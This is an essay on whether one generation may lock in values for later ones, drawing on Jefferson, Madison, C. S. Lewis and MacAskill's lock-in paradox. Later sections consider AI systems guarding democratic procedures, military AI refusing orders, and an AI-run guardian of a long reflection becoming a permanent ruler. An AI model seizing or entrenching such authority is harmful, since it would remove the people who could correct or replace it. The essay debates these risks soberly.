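Young people may notice some mistakes more easily because they haven't had time to get used to them. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that new people keep being born into a world that others have already arranged. In passages from *The Human Condition* (1958), excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *The Miracle That Saves the World* (2017), she argues that every newcomer can begin something new, and that natality may therefore matter more to politics than mortality does. Canovan, in her *Introduction* to the book, calls Arendt "preeminently the theorist of beginnings" and quotes her view that nobody can predict what a beginning will bring.

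Arendt doesn't fully explain why being born should give people this capacity. Her friend Hans Jonas, also a philosopher, gave a more concrete account in a 1991 lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (published in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, 2009). He argued that newcomers see the world for the first time and wonder at things others have stopped noticing, while older people have settled into their answers. In a crowded world, he thought, the old have to die to make room for the young. He concluded that, for the common good, medicine shouldn't try to extend life beyond its natural limit.

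He thought endless life would also be bad for the person living it. Memory is finite, so she would have to either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live in the past with no real present.

His view of newcomers fits the evidence that most adults seldom change their values permanently. But population growth and term limits could give newcomers room and influence without anyone dying. Most people would also want very strong evidence before refusing a life-saving medicine for the sake of other people's new ideas.

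Jonas valued newcomers partly because each is genetically unlike anyone before them, and he gave this as a reason never to clone people. If a society grew by copying AI systems from one set of weights, its new members would not be newcomers in this sense.

A new generation's values aren't always better, however. The Nazi students' league took control of Germany's national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler became chancellor.

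### Whether one generation may bind the next

Even if new generations were no wiser than their elders, they might have a right to decide for themselves. Thomas Jefferson, the American envoy in Paris when the French Revolution began, argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789) that one generation has no right to bind another.

He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not use it up. A man can't oblige the next occupant of his land to pay his debts, because he could then spend the income of several generations to come. A society has no more rights than its members have together, so a whole generation can't oblige the next to pay its debts either.

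Jefferson then worked out how long a generation lasts. He took a French table of deaths and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after that time, and that anyone who enforces one for longer is using force without right.

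The length of the term in Jefferson's argument depends on how quickly people die. If adult life lasted exactly 60 years, the same calculation would give a term of 30 years. If people stopped ageing and died only from accidents and a few diseases, it would give nearly 700. If rulers never died, Jefferson's rule would put no limit on how long they could bind everyone else.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something in return if they accept the improvements. A debt taken on to defeat an invader benefits people who aren't yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. Madison also pointed out that Jefferson's generations would decide by majority vote. The majority can bind the minority only because of an earlier agreement, so unless people can silently accept what they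 inherit, every new adult would have to consent to majority rule before anyone could hold a vote.

Madison's solution was tacit assent, which he thought we can infer when nobody objects. This works reasonably well when people are free to object. It would fail completely if rulers had designed the population's preferences, because nobody would ever object to anything, and whatever the rulers had fixed would count as having tacit assent.

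C. S. Lewis described something close to that case in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of wartime lectures that Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) published online. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, including later generations. Each generation shapes the next, which pushes back by altering what it inherits. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, they could no longer push back. Even with better machines, the descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, who would already have decided how their descendants would use those machines.

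Lewis called the few people who would hold this power the Conditioners. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too. The Conditioners would see every morality as something they could manufacture, so they would have no moral basis for choosing one and would end up following their strongest impulses.

This last step applies to fewer cases than the argument about power. A ruler who sincerely believes in his religion and makes sure all his descendants share it isn't choosing from outside morality. But his descendants still can't resist, so Lewis's complaint about power applies to him as much as to a cynic.

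Every generation influences later ones through the language it teaches, the cities it builds and the species it wipes out, so a ban on all influence would be impossible to obey. Jefferson and Lewis are more persuasive if we read them as objecting only to influence that later people can't undo.

### Reasons to fix some values

If later people can undo everything, they can undo good decisions too. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it remained legal until 1848. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were still registered, even though the Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution had forbidden racial restrictions on voting since 1870.

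Basic rights are worth much less to people who can't count on keeping them. Madison warned that if all laws lapsed every 19 years, property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, people would have less reason to work and invest, and people who wanted the old rules back would struggle violently with people who wanted new ones. He also thought a constitution gains some useful respect just from being old. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that some kinds of stability may be crucial if people want liberal democracy to last.

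Another cause for caution is that good reasons may not have driven much of the change in values so far. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that deliberation by experts has been a large force in changing values, and so doubts that it will become one. If he is right, our approval of past changes doesn't show that future ones will be improvements, because we judge the past changes by the values they gave us.

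But this doubt is an equally good reason not to lock in our current values. If fashion, wealth and war produced most of them, we have no more reason to make them permanent than to make permanent whatever values those forces produce next. Hanson's point weakens the case for change for its own sake, but it also gives us more reason to find better ways to change.

Lewis proposed a compromise in which a society fixes its moral foundations but keeps arguing about what they require. He believed that the great moral traditions share a set of basic principles, which he called the Tao, and that nobody can invent a new value. He thought an open mind was useful on other questions but foolish about these principles. In his view, a legitimate reformer shows that an accepted rule conflicts with a principle its defenders consider more basic, as abolitionists did when they asked Christian slaveholders how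 they would like to be slaves.

It is hard to say which principles are the foundations. The southern ministers who defended slavery from the Bible also thought they were defending basic principles. Lewis admitted that the line between legitimate and destructive criticism can be difficult to draw. Whoever drew it permanently would have a great deal of power.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's 2022 book argues that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a sweeping lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. If people lock in nothing, he expects military competition to decide the future. He would therefore protect free speech, encourage political experiments and prevent smaller lock-ins. He suggests as an ideal a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good society would be before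 doing anything irreversible.

In his 2025 essays, William MacAskill prefers a broader idea, "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. In this state, the risk of extinction would probably be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. The long reflection is one version of viatopia.

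Hanson replies that a body strong enough to protect a long reflection would also be strong enough to freeze values. He doesn't object to more deliberation, but thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger of the powers needed to organise it. He also suspects that many people who want to regulate competition, though not MacAskill, believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

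Germany's history is a small-scale test of whether some values should be protected from change. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, letting Hitler's government make laws on its own. The police had already arrested many of the Communist members, and Nazi stormtroopers surrounded the building. The drafters of the 1949 constitution responded by forbidding any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The new constitutional court could ban parties that attacked the democratic order, and it banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

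This supports MacAskill in one respect, since fixing a few principles hasn't stopped German values from changing. Sex between men was a crime until 1969, and parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2017. The party bans support Hanson, because a court that protects open debate has to decide which views are too dangerous to allow. But the judges now serve for 12 years and can't be reappointed, and Germans can move to neighbouring countries. A world body guarding a long reflection would leave people nowhere else to move, and if AI ran it, those in charge might never be replaced.

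A longer reflection also gives the guardian more time to become a permanent ruler. If the chance of this were 1% each century, it would be about 10% over ten centuries and about 39% over fifty. People who accept the paradox therefore have reason to keep the fixed part small and any guardian's term much shorter than the reflection.

### Commitments that expire

One of MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary. This would deliberately end each generation's hold on its successors, as death has done by accident. Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law isn't an adequate substitute for an expiry date. Legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them and bribes corrupt them, so a law can stay in force after it has lost public support.

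A simple example shows how much the default matters. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to pass a law, and each decides independently whether to keep it when it comes up for review.

| Chance that each of the three favours the law | Law survives if it lasts until repealed | Law survives if it expires unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 51% |
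| 95% | more than 99.9% | 86% |

In the first row, a law that all three probably oppose still survives about half the time if they have to repeal it, which was Jefferson's complaint. In the third row, a law that all three probably support disappears about half the time if they have to renew it, which is the instability that worried Madison. Expiry therefore suits grants of power better than protections. A society might let emergency powers lapse every few years but keep the right to a fair trial unless legislators openly repeal it.

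Temporary commitments fail when the people they restrain control the renewal. The Enabling Act was temporary and should have expired in April 1937. A Nazi parliament renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Democracies also extend time limits. Jefferson wanted copyrights to last 19 years, and the first American copyright law gave authors 14 with the option of 14 more. Copyrights now last for the author's life plus 70 years, and in 1998 Congress added 20 years to existing ones. If the officials who vote on renewal never age, the same people could renew the same powers for centuries.

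### Closing every route except votes

*AGI and Lock-in* also describes an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. An AGI could, for example, guarantee that civilisation always makes its decisions democratically. Conquest and rebellion could no longer overturn the government, but rulers would still have to respond to the public. Elections would replace the pressure from rivals and rebels, and policy would change as voters' views changed.

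The designers would have to decide whether voters could abolish voting. If they could, a single bad election might end the system for good. Even if the chance of that were only 1% per generation, it would more likely than not happen within 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. If voters couldn't abolish voting, the designers would have fixed one value permanently, as the lock-in paradox implies they must.

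The system could also keep its elections while losing what makes them useful. Once software minds can copy themselves, someone has to decide who counts as a voter, and whoever designs new voters can decide future elections in advance. Voters who all rely on the same AI adviser might also seldom disagree with it. An AGI that guarded only the voting procedure would not prevent these problems, because the votes would still be counted accurately.

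### Limits on autocracy after AGI

MacAskill's list of ways to keep options open begins with preventing autocracy after AGI. The aim is to replace the check that soldiers and officials provided by refusing to obey, and the competition that keeps any one faction from ruling alone.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed in 2025 that military AI should refuse illegal orders. What such an AI would refuse depends on the law at the time. The Tsar's order to fire on demonstrators in Petrograd was lawful, and the soldiers who refused it were mutineers. An AI that refused only illegal orders would have kept firing. In Germany after March 1933, an AI that enforced the old constitution would have blocked much of what the government did, but one that accepted the Enabling Act would have obeyed.

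Designers could instead have the AI enforce certain principles regardless of the law. This closes the loophole, but it makes the AI, or the people who choose its principles, the final authority. Spreading control over several developers, agencies and countries would reduce that danger because no one group could change all the systems. But some of them could still act together, and a country that limited its military AI might lose to one that didn't.

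### AI systems that follow moral change

In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and several colleagues released a set of tools called ProgressGym. They trained 18 language models on historical texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, so that each would reflect the values of its period. Researchers can use the models in sequence to test whether a method of training AI keeps up with changing values, predicts the next change, or handles the way AI and human values influence each other.

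A method that worked would give exactly copied AI systems a way to change, replacing some of what imperfect transmission has done. A system that only follows human values will always lag somewhat behind them. In the 2026 model of personal assistants by Google DeepMind researchers, that lag also slowed change in the users' own values.

Anticipating change avoids the lag but creates a more serious problem, because a forecast that extends a trend doesn't show whether the trend is progress. A system that had learned from French writing and law up to 1794 might have predicted the end of slavery everywhere in the French empire, which would have proved wrong eight years later. A system that learned from Louisiana between 1896 and 1904 would have predicted that Black citizens would soon have no vote. The texts these systems learn from are also a biased sample, since for centuries few people could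 write, and slaves and peasants left little record of what they thought was right.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose approval of some practice has risen from 30% to 40%, then 50%, and a widely used AI starts advising people as if it had already reached 60%. If approval then rises to 60%, nobody can tell whether the AI predicted the change or caused it. Developers could reduce this risk by having the system present its forecast as a question, with the arguments on each side, while still basing its advice on the values people hold now. Values would then change only if people found the arguments convincing, which has rarely been required for values to change in the past.
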